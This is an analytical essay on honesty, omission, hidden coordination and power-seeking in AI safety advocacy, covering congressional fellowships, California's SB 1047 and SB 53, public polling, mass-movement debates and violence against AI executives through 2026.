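Their best argument was that one person's silence can keep others silent. Suppose ten advisers all privately want AGI development to stop. One will say so whatever the others do, another will say so if one person already has, a third if two have, and so on. If nobody discourages them, all ten speak. If a colleague persuades the boldest to keep quiet for the sake of credibility, the other nine keep quiet too, and a senator who asks around concludes that nobody serious wants to stop. Real people don't fit such a regular pattern, and if the second-boldest needed five others to go first, no one would follow the boldest. But the example shows why asking others to be quiet can do more damage than being quiet yourself.

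Leahy and Gabe's main example was the scaling policies in which AI companies promise to add safeguards as their models improve. They said that many safety researchers praised these policies in public much more loudly than they admitted wanting AI development to stop. As a result, Leahy and Gabe wrote, people kept telling them that their view was a minority one and that there was an acceptable way to continue. They accused Paul Christiano of the "loudest silence".

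Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, but he thought a slowdown would have serious downsides and would need clearer evidence of danger. Another researcher thought good scaling policies could bring the risk below 5% if a regulator required them. He said many of the accused also expected milder measures to work. If so, they weren't concealing the belief that Leahy and Gabe attributed to them. The dispute was therefore partly about what people had said in private, which readers couldn't check.

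A commenter on the post objected that backing a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, as long as she doesn't hide that she would prefer $20. This seems right, and it means the researcher in the senator's office can ask for safety tests without mentioning a halt. But if the senator asks what she would do in his place, she should tell him.

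Alfour later explained that by a lie he meant any communication that predictably makes people more wrong, even by accident. On that definition, an honest newcomer who repeats her organisation's mistakes can be a liar. The definition identifies a real harm, because a senator ends up equally misinformed whether or not the advocate meant to mislead. But most listeners take "lie" to imply bad faith, and much of the discussion that followed was about that accusation instead of whether advocates should speak more plainly.

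### Four ways to mislead a senator

*Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023) is a calmer treatment. It is a conversation between Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and a policy worker writing as OliviaJ, who had spent about half a year at Conjecture before moving to Washington. Their examples, and some from other advocates, help separate four practices that "Lying is Cowardice, Not Strategy" treated as one.

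Lying in the ordinary sense means saying what you believe is false. An adviser who puts the chance of extinction at 20% and tells a senator that it is remote has lied. Real cases are rarely this clear. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, who heads the research organisation RAND, what risk AGI posed and how soon it might matter. Matheny said he didn't know, and recommended outside tests, audits and tracking of computing power. Habryka believed that Matheny was far more worried than this suggested and thought the answer was deliberately obscure. Another researcher thought that calling the answer a lie was a stretch. Someone without a firm estimate can truthfully say "I don't know", but if they think the risk may be large, they can say that too.

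Omission means leaving out something the listener would want to know. About ten civil society groups sent an international consultation a joint submission that named no specific risk, though most of them had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI. They wanted the submission to gain them access to officials, and feared that officials would stop reading at the first danger they disagreed with. The French think tank CeSIA spent two weeks deciding whether to sign, then sent its own submission, which named the risks.

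An advocate can also mislead through emphasis. Many advocates whose greatest fear is an AI takeover argue for regulation by talking about AI-designed bioweapons, because officials find these easier to believe in. The advocates do consider bioweapons a real danger. But a lawmaker acting on this argument may require companies that sell DNA to screen their orders, which would be a good law, and then believe that he has dealt with the problem.

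Hidden coordination concerns who is speaking, not what they say. Some people in AI governance asked OliviaJ to play down their friendship with her if anyone asked how they knew each other. She was sad and frustrated that her friends would see her as disloyal for telling the truth. Habryka had often heard of people in Washington who recruited like-minded colleagues into important posts and told them to keep quiet about the connection.

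OliviaJ thought an advocate could leave extinction out of a meeting when there was too much to explain, and could also leave out her links to effective altruism, as long as she answered honestly if asked and didn't ask others to conceal anything. Habryka was stricter about affiliations. He accepted that people may hide who they are from those who would treat them very unreasonably, as gay people and dissidents have had to. But he thought effective altruists lost that excuse when FTX collapsed, because Bankman-Fried had also been influencing regulation through a network that few outsiders understood. If officials discovered another such network on their own, Habryka expected them to become suspicious of everyone in it.

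OliviaJ also worried about tone. Advocates often tell officials that AI has immense potential and immense risks, and that policy must balance innovation with safety. She thought advocates who say this don't sound as if they believe everybody might die, though she wouldn't call it a lie. An official who hears it may add a line about catastrophic risk to a press release and feel that he has responded. She admitted that officials can ridicule and dismiss an advocate who sounds grave.

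### The fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI legislation with the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing that the government license developers of advanced AI.

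Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called this a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and the fellows might help write laws affecting both. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the arrangement looked like an attempt to hide who was behind the fellows. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that Congress would neglect bias and privacy, and that it would create licences only the richest companies could obtain.

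Much of the arrangement was already public. Horizon stated on its website where its fellows worked and mentioned the one from OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy stated on a web page that fellows would help draft legislation. American law lets nonprofits pay such salaries, and other groups do the same. But Open Philanthropy wouldn't say how much it had spent beyond an initial sum of about $3 million, and Horizon didn't answer when Politico asked what share of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. Both said they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. In a document from August 2022, however, Open Philanthropy had said the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

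Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship pursued no policy goals and did not direct fellows to particular offices. He said Congress needed its own technical staff, partly so that corporate lobbyists didn't overpower it, and hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said the organisation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and rejected the idea that money motivated anyone involved. Several of the offices said senators or senior staff made the decisions.

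The suggestion that fellows were serving AI companies is the weakest part of the case. Altman had asked Congress for licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it looked like "picking winners". Politico also didn't identify any clause that a fellow had written to help a company.

A better criticism is that lawmakers could mistake one donor's influence for agreement among independent experts. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year and supplied nearly all the funding of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A senator who gets the same warning from a fellow in his office, a RAND witness and a Georgetown report may think he has three separate sources. RAND and the Georgetown centre both say that funders don't influence their conclusions, but their researchers may share a view because the same donor found each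 of them convincing.

One episode in the article comes closer to hidden coordination. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, sent a detailed licensing proposal to a network of policy groups and said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said this was because the proposal wasn't final, which is an ordinary reason to keep a draft private, but critics of licensing could not examine a plan that congressional staffers had already seen.

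The programme kept growing. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, and that Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican offices in Congress and six in Democratic ones. One worked for Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill to give American buyers priority in buying advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI, which supports Horizon's statement that it doesn't require agreement.

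A fellow could remove most of the suspicion by telling the people she advises who pays her and staying out of decisions about companies in which her funder has a stake. Both speakers in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* were glad Politico had published the story, though OliviaJ wished those involved had told it first. Habryka thought about writing a fuller account that named people and organisations, but hesitated because he had promised too many of them confidentiality and expected to make a lot of enemies.

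### Telling lawmakers directly

ControlAI's plan is based on the idea that most lawmakers have never heard warnings about extinction, and so haven't rejected them. Its staff send politicians cold emails, then meet those who agree and tell them about superintelligence, the risk of extinction and the binding rules ControlAI wants. Alfour says policy experts had warned that politicians couldn't hear such things and had recommended talking about "current issues" instead.

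ControlAI's British results are good evidence against that warning. If all 112 of its supporters were among the roughly 150 lawmakers it had briefed by February 2026, about three in four of those briefed agreed to support it. One ControlAI employee later used the same approach in Canada, where a cross-party group of members of parliament signed a statement and parliament held hearings on superintelligence.

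The figure is weaker evidence of how persuasive the briefings are. A politician who answers a cold email about human extinction is probably more open to the subject than one who deletes it, and the House of Commons alone has 650 members. Supporting a campaign is also much easier for a lawmaker than voting against her party. And ControlAI was working after ChatGPT had appeared and the heads of the AI companies had signed a public warning, so its success can't show that the experts would have been wrong in 2019. One critic of Alfour's post thought that a year spent getting more money and better tests for the UK AI Security Institute might do as much good as a year of briefings, but no one has compared the two.

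Blunt advocates can mislead people too. In 2023 ControlAI displayed a picture of Dario Amodei with the claim that AI had a one in four chance of causing human extinction. Amodei had put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10% to 25%. ControlAI had used the top of his range and substituted a worse outcome. Someone who worked on the campaign said that the staff constantly asked each other whether their claims were true, and found them more careful about this than many people in Washington. Habryka recalled that Gabe had once pressed LessWrong to delete comments critical of OpenAI, saying they made diplomacy harder. OliviaJ had heard a somewhat different account from Conjecture.

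Before ControlAI began briefing lawmakers about extinction, it ran a campaign against deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of real people. Habryka later called the campaign misleading. He thought it exaggerated the problem with carefully selected statistics and relied on mood more than argument. He also suspected that ControlAI did not think deepfakes were so bad and was using the issue to slow AI down.

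Alfour denied that the campaign misled anyone. He pointed out that its web page did contain an argument: anyone can copy a face from one photograph or a voice from a ten-second clip, and people use such copies for fraud and nonconsensual pornography. A longer report gave the details. He asked Habryka which passages made deepfakes seem worse than they are, and said Habryka had never sent him the case against regulating them. Alfour had himself listed the campaign among the short-lived efforts that ControlAI had since dropped.

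His reply addresses the charge that the campaign had no arguments, and most people would agree that fake pornography is a serious wrong whatever they think about extinction. But the reply doesn't settle Habryka's suspicion about motives, which Habryka had presented as a guess. "Lying is Cowardice, Not Strategy" implies a demanding test for this case, which is whether a politician who supported the deepfake campaign knew that the people behind it were much more afraid of extinction.

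### The case for working quietly

Policy specialists worry that inexperienced advocates will "poison the well" for later ones. Suppose some enthusiastic newcomers meet a congressional staffer and propose licensing AI developers, but don't know which committee would handle the bill. The staffer is polite but decides they are fools. When an experienced group brings him a much better version six months later, he associates it with the newcomers. Staffers have too many proposals to read, so they rely on who else supports an idea. OliviaJ had heard second-hand of an office that took someone less seriously after that person mentioned extinction.

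Experts who don't campaign publicly can also get access that campaigners can't. The head of CeSIA says that international bodies invite his organisation to technical meetings partly because they don't see it as an advocacy group. A specialist who helps a government institute test models can reduce risk without persuading any minister that AI may end the world.

The drawback is that nobody hears the reasons. An official who adopts a testing rule without understanding why has no answer when a company says the rule is holding back growth. CeSIA once took the page about risks off its website to look more respectable, and its head now considers this a mistake. Habryka thinks that for about five years the movement's governance specialists were the people most likely to tell others not to discuss extinction publicly, and that the 2023 open letters then did more to change policy than their caution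 had. He also offered a different explanation, that nobody would have listened before ChatGPT, and there isn't enough evidence to tell which is right.

A mature movement could have both kinds of advocate, as long as the quiet ones don't ask the loud ones to stop. But the director of the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington advocacy group, argued in 2025 that the movement had far too few people talking to lawmakers. From organisations' websites and staff profiles, he counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on American AI governance and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

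He left out technical safety researchers, government employees and his own ten staff. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1. He calculated that the ratio would fall to a little under 3 if researchers also spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and were half as good at it. He had to judge many jobs by their titles, and did not publish the list. He also had an interest in the answer, because most of the field's big donors had refused to fund his group.

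He argues that policy research helps only through the people who use it, so a movement with few advocates wastes most of what its researchers find. Whether 3.6 researchers per advocate is too many depends on how much each kind of work adds. If salaries are equal, the balance is right when moving one person from research to advocacy would not change the movement's influence. At the present ratio, that would require 1% more research to add 3.6 times as much influence as 1% more advocacy.

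That is hard to believe if the only aim is to pass existing proposals, but easier if those proposals may be wrong. In 2021 an Open Philanthropy official who funded this work thought it unclear which policies would help, so more advocates then would have had little to ask for. By 2023 he tentatively supported several policies.

The head of CeSIA thinks there should be as many advocates as researchers, or even three times as many. He also says that a single meeting changes very little, citing studies in which a ten-minute doorstep conversation moved people's attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. ControlAI's results look much better, perhaps because the lawmakers it met had not yet formed an opinion. But a lawmaker who forms an opinion in one meeting may abandon it after meeting an AI company's lobbyist, so advocates have to meet lawmakers more than once.

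### California's bargain

When lawmakers do listen, advocates have to decide what to concede. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophes such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Action California and the youth group Encode Justice sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped write and promote it.

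Anthropic said in July that it would support the bill only if Wiener changed it. It wanted the state to punish companies for causing catastrophes, and to interfere less with how they tried to prevent them. Wiener accepted many of its requests in August. He also dropped criminal penalties for lying to the state about safety, leaving civil ones. The table compares both versions of the bill with SB 53, the law California eventually passed.

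| | SB 1047 before August 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophic harm | Take "reasonable care" | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Penalties before any harm | Broad | Only for an imminent threat | Up to $1 million for each violation |
| New regulator | A Frontier Model Division | A board with narrower powers | None; companies report incidents to the state's emergency office |
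| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audits | Required | Required | Not required |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

After the August changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic wasn't certain. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead. Former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders publicly criticised the company's position, since Altman had asked Congress for regulation the year before. A company can sincerely prefer federal law to state law, but if it uses that preference to defeat a state bill, it should be able to name a federal bill with similar duties that it supports.

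The legislature passed SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public false confidence when smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. Anthropic endorsed the new bill, but OpenAI did not and asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European rules as complying with California's.

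A compromise is honest if the advocates say publicly what they have given up and don't overstate what remains. Moving from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" easily meets that test. Nobody can give much assurance about a technology that its makers don't understand, and courts have long experience judging whether someone took reasonable care.

Wiener and the sponsors also traded openly when they gave up most penalties that could apply before a disaster, but this was a large concession. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected cost to everyone is $10 billion. The company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $1 billion, and it will take the risk for $2 billion of extra profit. Penalties after the event work worst for the largest catastrophes, and they don't work at all for extinction. In return for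 their concessions, Wiener and the sponsors got a lukewarm letter from Anthropic and no signature from Newsom. Anthropic didn't break a promise, because Wiener and the sponsors hadn't accepted everything it asked for, but they had made their concessions before knowing what they would get in return.

SB 53 lost much more. An early version would have required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement before the final vote. The law is still useful because it requires large developers to report serious incidents within 15 days, protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, and lets the state fine a company for ignoring its own safety framework.

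However, a company that risks a fine for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less. OpenAI's legally binding framework of 2026 left out the promise to stop development that its voluntary one contains. An advocate can honestly tell the senator that California's law requires companies to write down and publish their precautions. If she also wants someone to check those precautions and have the power to stop a release, she should tell him that the law provides for neither.

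## The charge of seeking power, and proposed new norms, 2024 to 2026

Briefing lawmakers, paying congressional fellows and funding research all give the AI safety movement more influence. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) called the movement "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power. The definition does not depend on motives, so a group of entirely selfless people could fit it. Ngo also accepted that doing the right thing often takes some power.

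He gave six examples: raising a lot of money, gaining influence inside governments and companies, trying to control how AI systems get their values, favouring job and grant applicants who worry about AI risk, keeping research and models secret, and recruiting students, including some in high school. He thought the movement did more of this than most advocacy groups. Its members tend to judge acts by their results, and power helps with almost any result. Many of them also believe that the rest of the world will act too late, and they have concentrated on elites who share their motives.

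Ordinary advocacy also seeks influence. Trade unions and environmental groups raise money, lobby, hire people who agree with them and recruit on campuses, so four of Ngo's six examples would describe them too. He conceded that nobody gets anything done without some power-seeking, and he offered no measurement to support the comparison. The other two examples are more distinctive, since a campaign against smoking doesn't keep its research secret for fear of what others would do with it, or hope to influence the values of future machines.

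### Why outsiders push back

Ngo next claimed that the world has strong defences against groups that gain power. Outsiders can't see motives, and people who want power usually have a good argument for getting it, so many outsiders pay more attention to who would end up stronger than to the argument. Ngo considered this sensible, and thought it explained why the movement had attracted hostile journalism, complaints about billionaire philanthropy, questions about whose values AI would follow, and a rival movement for open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify.

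He also expected the struggle to intensify. By 2024 there had been few big fights over AI because few people saw control of it as an important kind of power. Once they did, people who were extremely good at winning such fights would join in, and plans that depended on gaining power would become harder to carry out. This forecast has held up well. By late 2026 the president, the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the chief executives of the largest AI companies were arguing about who should set limits on AI.

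Ngo suggested that the movement should work harder on legitimacy, for example by informing the public or designing ways to stop anyone, including its own members, from gaining too much power. He also wanted it to care less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent. He expected capable people to take the risks seriously as the evidence improved. An advocate who followed this advice might help a sceptical but able senator hire a good technical adviser, without insisting that the adviser share the advocate's fears.

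The advice about competence depends on having time to learn from accidents. An able official who learns quickly is very useful if the early accidents are small, but much less so if the first serious one is a catastrophe. He may also competently pursue the wrong goal, such as winning the AI race.

Ngo later added a third suggestion, which he thought might matter most. He advised people to make contributions that would help if the rest of the world cooperated, and said that nobody, except perhaps the US president, should take on the job of ensuring success. He argued that people who feel they must *ensure* a good outcome will want to control everyone who could spoil it. Others resist, the plan goes wrong, and the planners become more worried and try to gain still more control.

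He was working at OpenAI when he wrote this, and he disclosed it. His job gave him an obvious interest in directing suspicion towards the company's critics. He acknowledged that AI companies also seek power, but said he had concentrated on the movement partly because everyone already knew this about the companies. That is a fair reason for his focus, but he gave the companies only one paragraph even though they are more powerful than the movement.

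A later reviewer on the same site gave the post a score of zero, for a different reason. He accepted its facts but thought Ngo had misunderstood the cause of the backlash. In his view, American voters have sorted so thoroughly into two camps that almost any prominent issue becomes partisan, and only electoral reform, such as proportional voting, would change this. If he is right, modest behaviour won't protect the movement, and it has to choose between keeping its issue obscure, so that both parties can support it, and making it prominent and therefore divisive.

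### The charge of regulatory capture

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry, or one company in it, gets the rules to serve its own interests. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, and blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reports that he also called the company left-wing and accused it of employing Democrats to lobby for the Biden administration's policies.

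Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later his chief executive, Amodei (2025), answered at length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, without naming Sacks. He pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He said the company preferred one federal standard to many state laws, and that harming startups would make no sense because they were among its most important customers.

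The exemption is his best argument. Suppose that complying with a safety law costs every company $5 million a year. That would be 10% of revenue for a startup with $50 million a year, but only 0.07% for Anthropic, which then had $7 billion a year. A law without an exemption could therefore protect Anthropic from small competitors. Under SB 53, the startup would pay nothing, and the smallest company that has to comply would pay 1% of its revenue. Anthropic would still have some advantage, since 1% is much more than 0.07%, but a company trying to drive out startups would be unlikely to have asked for the exemption.

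Much of the rest of Amodei's statement concerns Anthropic's good relations with the government. He mentions a $200 million defence agreement, praise for President Trump's AI plan, and an advisory council that includes former Trump officials. This answers the accusation that Anthropic is partisan, but it does little to reassure someone who suspects that the company wants influence over whoever is in power.

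Sacks offered no evidence about motives, and it is hard to see what evidence could settle the question, because a company that sincerely fears AI might support the same bill as one that wants to burden its rivals. Outsiders can at least check who would pay under the bill and who would be exempt. Safety groups that support a bill can help by publishing an estimate of what it would cost their corporate funders and those funders' competitors.

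### The case against a mass movement

If people distrust a small elite that seeks power, the movement could look to the public for support instead. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* recommends informing the public but does not propose organising it. In September 2025 several groups were trying to organise the public, and Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, urged them to stop.

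He first considered what such a movement would demand. Large movements hold together around simple demands and find it painful to change them. But nobody yet knows which AI policies will work, and advances in the technology keep making old proposals obsolete. If campaigners had built a movement in 2023 around pausing AI development at the level of GPT-4, their demand would have been unworkable two years later. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. Leaders of an AI movement who wanted to change course would have no agreed figure to cite, because the risk of extinction can't be observed in the same way.

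Leicht also expected other causes to take over the movement. Complicated arguments about losing control of AI don't draw large crowds to protests, so organisers would have to appeal to anger about jobs, inequality or technology companies. Politicians could then satisfy the protesters with laws that did nothing about catastrophic risks.

Leicht's most original argument was that organising support can make it less valuable. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Leicht thought the vote went this way partly because senators believed the opposition to the ban was spontaneous. A senator who gets 5,000 calls cares less about those 5,000 votes than about what he can infer from them about everyone else. If he learns that a foundation paid to organise the calls, he can infer much less, and he may start to discount the genuine ones too. Leicht reported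 that senior officials in the administration were already tracking where AI safety groups got their money.

He preferred narrow organisations that speak for one group, such as artists worried about copyright or workers worried about their jobs. His model was Encode, a youth group that had worked on laws against sexual images of children. Such groups are harder to capture because they already have a definite purpose, and their mistakes don't discredit everyone who works on AI safety.

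However, one of his own objections applies to this solution. If the same few donors paid for a youth group, an artists' group and a workers' group, a journalist could call them fronts, which would be more damaging because they had looked independent. The groups would need to publish their funding, and preferably get most of it from the people they claim to represent.

Defenders of mass movements cite historical examples. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Joseph Miller, who leads the protest group PauseAI in Britain, on the campaign against the slave trade. A few people started it, and they combined work in parliament with growing public support to oppose an industry deeply embedded in the economy. The campaigners formed their committee in 1787 and won a ban on the trade in 1807, but slavery itself lasted about three more decades. Activists who expect AGI within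 a few years can't wait that long, though public opinion on AI has already moved much faster.

### What the polls show

By late 2026, American public opinion favored caution about AI. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five high-quality surveys because he distrusted the wording of any single one. The wording affected the size of the gap, but all five found more negative views than positive. In one, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the concerned share had risen from 37% in 2021, and among adults under 30 it had passed half for the first time.

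In a September poll of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). When asked which party would handle AI better, 39% said they trusted neither. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Slightly fewer than half gave the same importance to competing with China. An advocate who tells a senator that "China will get there first" is therefore raising a concern that matters less to the senator's voters than human control of AI.

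Extinction remains a less common fear. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction, compared with 73% for the hacking of secure computer systems and 65% for the loss of many jobs, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A third is still a large share for an idea that politicians treated as science fiction until recently.

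Leicht and his opponents disagree about whether people who join a campaign over jobs would ever care about losing control of AI, and these results help answer that question. If about 80% of Americans want the government to make human control a high priority, and about 80% want the same for protecting workers, then at least 60% must want both. Most people who are worried about jobs therefore already care about human control. But they may use "human control" to mean something like a person checking an insurance decision, which is different from what a safety researcher means.

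The polls are a weaker guide to what voters will do. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports strong support for a bill that would also ban superintelligence, but people can agree with a pollster without having to act on their answer. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* argues that large majorities already want AI developed more carefully but don't yet consider the issue extremely important, and that politicians would respond if they did.

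In one poll around the November midterm elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* points out that more voters cited corruption, the cost of living, the war with Iran or immigration. The question also combined AI with data centres, so the 56% could include voters who were concerned only about data centres raising their electricity bills.

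### Broad coalitions and single causes

Data centres are the best test so far of what a coalition can achieve. In November 2026, voters in ten states decided local questions about them, and backed restrictions or rejected new projects in 44 of the 45 with complete counts. The campaigns were mostly about noise, the environment and utility bills. The Center for AI Safety warns that the restrictions may do little to reduce catastrophic risk, because companies can build elsewhere and can improve their models without more computing power.

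This fits Leicht's prediction, because protesters won a victory they could count but that hardly affected the danger safety advocates fear most. But it may also have created allies. Brendan Steinhauser, who helped to build the conservative Tea Party movement, and his wife, Randan, now recruit Republicans, parents and faith leaders to oppose dangerous AI. In Shapira's *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, they defend data centre protests as a necessary step towards regulating superintelligence. Their host doubts that the steps will come quickly enough. Nobody has yet followed a group of data centre protesters to find out how many go on to support limits on AI models, and a safety organisation could do this fairly cheaply.

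Coalitions also need a common aim. Cathy Rogers, who studies social movements, told Transformer that the climate movement can contain very different groups because they all want to slow global warming. She could imagine AI campaigners agreeing on one goal if they met regularly, but wasn't sure they would. The American branch of PauseAI welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they support a pause. This condition protects the group's main demand but excludes people who only want better rules for chatbots.

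Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that the problems with jobs, surveillance and data centres have the same cause, a small set of investors and executives whom nobody holds to account. This view gives the coalition a common opponent, but it omits the risk that even a government laboratory under perfect democratic control could lose control of an AI system.

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues for more restraint. It gives the example of an astronomer who warns Congress about an asteroid and then spends her evenings posting about zoning reform. Her views on zoning may be correct, but people will start to doubt that the asteroid is a serious threat. Safety advocates can't avoid politics, since they want laws and treaties, but on this view they should drop what the essay calls "hobby politics", such as airing their opinions on immigration or the Middle East. It recommends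 that organisations stay nonpartisan, that people in public roles keep other causes to themselves, and that the movement cultivate champions in both parties.

The essay's cautionary example is climate change, which campaigners presented as a danger to everybody. Companies that stood to lose from climate policy spent decades portraying it as a left-wing cause, and the essay says activists helped them by taking up every other cause on the left. A commenter objected that this is too simple, since about half of the prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, support action on climate.

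Another commenter thought that AI safety advocates should have joined the left long ago. He said that people who strongly disliked the left had gone to work for AI companies without being suspicious enough of the profit motive. The reply was that much of the left believes AI doesn't work, which makes it hard for them to ally with people who think AI may take over the world. Republicans would also hold the presidency until the 2028 election at the earliest, and some of them, such as Senator Josh Hawley, were already worried about AI.

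The late 2026 polls suggest which alliances would be most partisan. The first row of the table comes from the September poll and the others from the October one.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 points |
| High risk that people can't make decisions without AI | 68% | 55% | 13 points |
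| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| High risk of greater economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 points |

Inequality divides the parties the most. Jobs divide them much less, since majorities of both see a high risk that many jobs will be lost, and similar shares want the government to protect workers. So a safety group could work with a trade union on a law about AI and jobs without becoming partisan, but it would have more trouble if it also endorsed the union's views on taxing the rich. This is compatible with the asteroid argument, because a law about AI and jobs is related to the group's work on AI rather than a separate interest.

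### Losing control of a movement

In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat allegedly made by an activist. The activist was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, a group opposed to superintelligence. Transformer reported that Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence of any kind. Before dawn on April 10, 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a manifesto with the names and addresses of other AI executives.

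According to Transformer, the suspect had written about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Other people in AI safety quickly condemned the attack, while many strangers on social media celebrated it. Within two days, police arrested two more people on suspicion of shooting at the house. The two reportedly had no connection to the first man, and police released them while the investigation continued.

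Thirty-four messages can't show that PauseAI influenced him. But an open movement can't choose its members, and only one of them has to decide that violence is justified for an attack to happen. This is the unilateralist's curse again. If each member has a one in 100,000 chance of attacking someone in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is about 10% with 10,000 members and 63% with 100,000.

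Organising may also make each person less dangerous. Transformer's article argues that campaigns give angry people something better to do, and that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence against oil executives one might have expected. In the example, if belonging to a well-run movement cut each person's chance of violence to one in a million, 100,000 members would be no more dangerous than the original 10,000. Nobody knows the real figures, but keeping the movement small wouldn't remove the danger, because people can read about extinction without joining anything.

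Leaders have more influence over their own language. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to direct its public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said that the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the companies' laboratories and "burn them down". He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down. Condemning violence after an attack is easy and necessary, but refusing to joke about it beforehand does more to convince a frightened 20-year-old that the condemnation is sincere.

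Lawful disruption is a harder case. The British group Insulate Britain blocked major roads and made itself very unpopular, but Rogers's organisation credits it with drawing attention to home insulation and helping more moderate groups to change policy. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates this way if the public can tell them apart. He doubts the public could do so in AI safety, where radicals and moderates often share donors and friends.

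### Ngo's three norms

By August 2026 Ngo had become much harsher. In *What just happened?*, he wrote that the alignment community had lost any moral right to seek power on altruistic grounds. He objected to people who care about alignment gaining power under false pretences, and without enough integrity to match that power, though he still didn't object to their gaining power in itself.

He proposed three norms. People should choose as if they were deciding for many others as well as themselves. They should publish the beliefs that a decision rests on, and say so publicly when those beliefs turn out to be false or their reasons change. And they should be willing to give up money, prestige or power.

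In a hypothetical case, a campaign against a new data centre invites the director of a small safety group to join. The campaign has a mailing list of 40,000 people, and one of its donors will give her group $300,000 a year if she stops talking about extinction at rallies.

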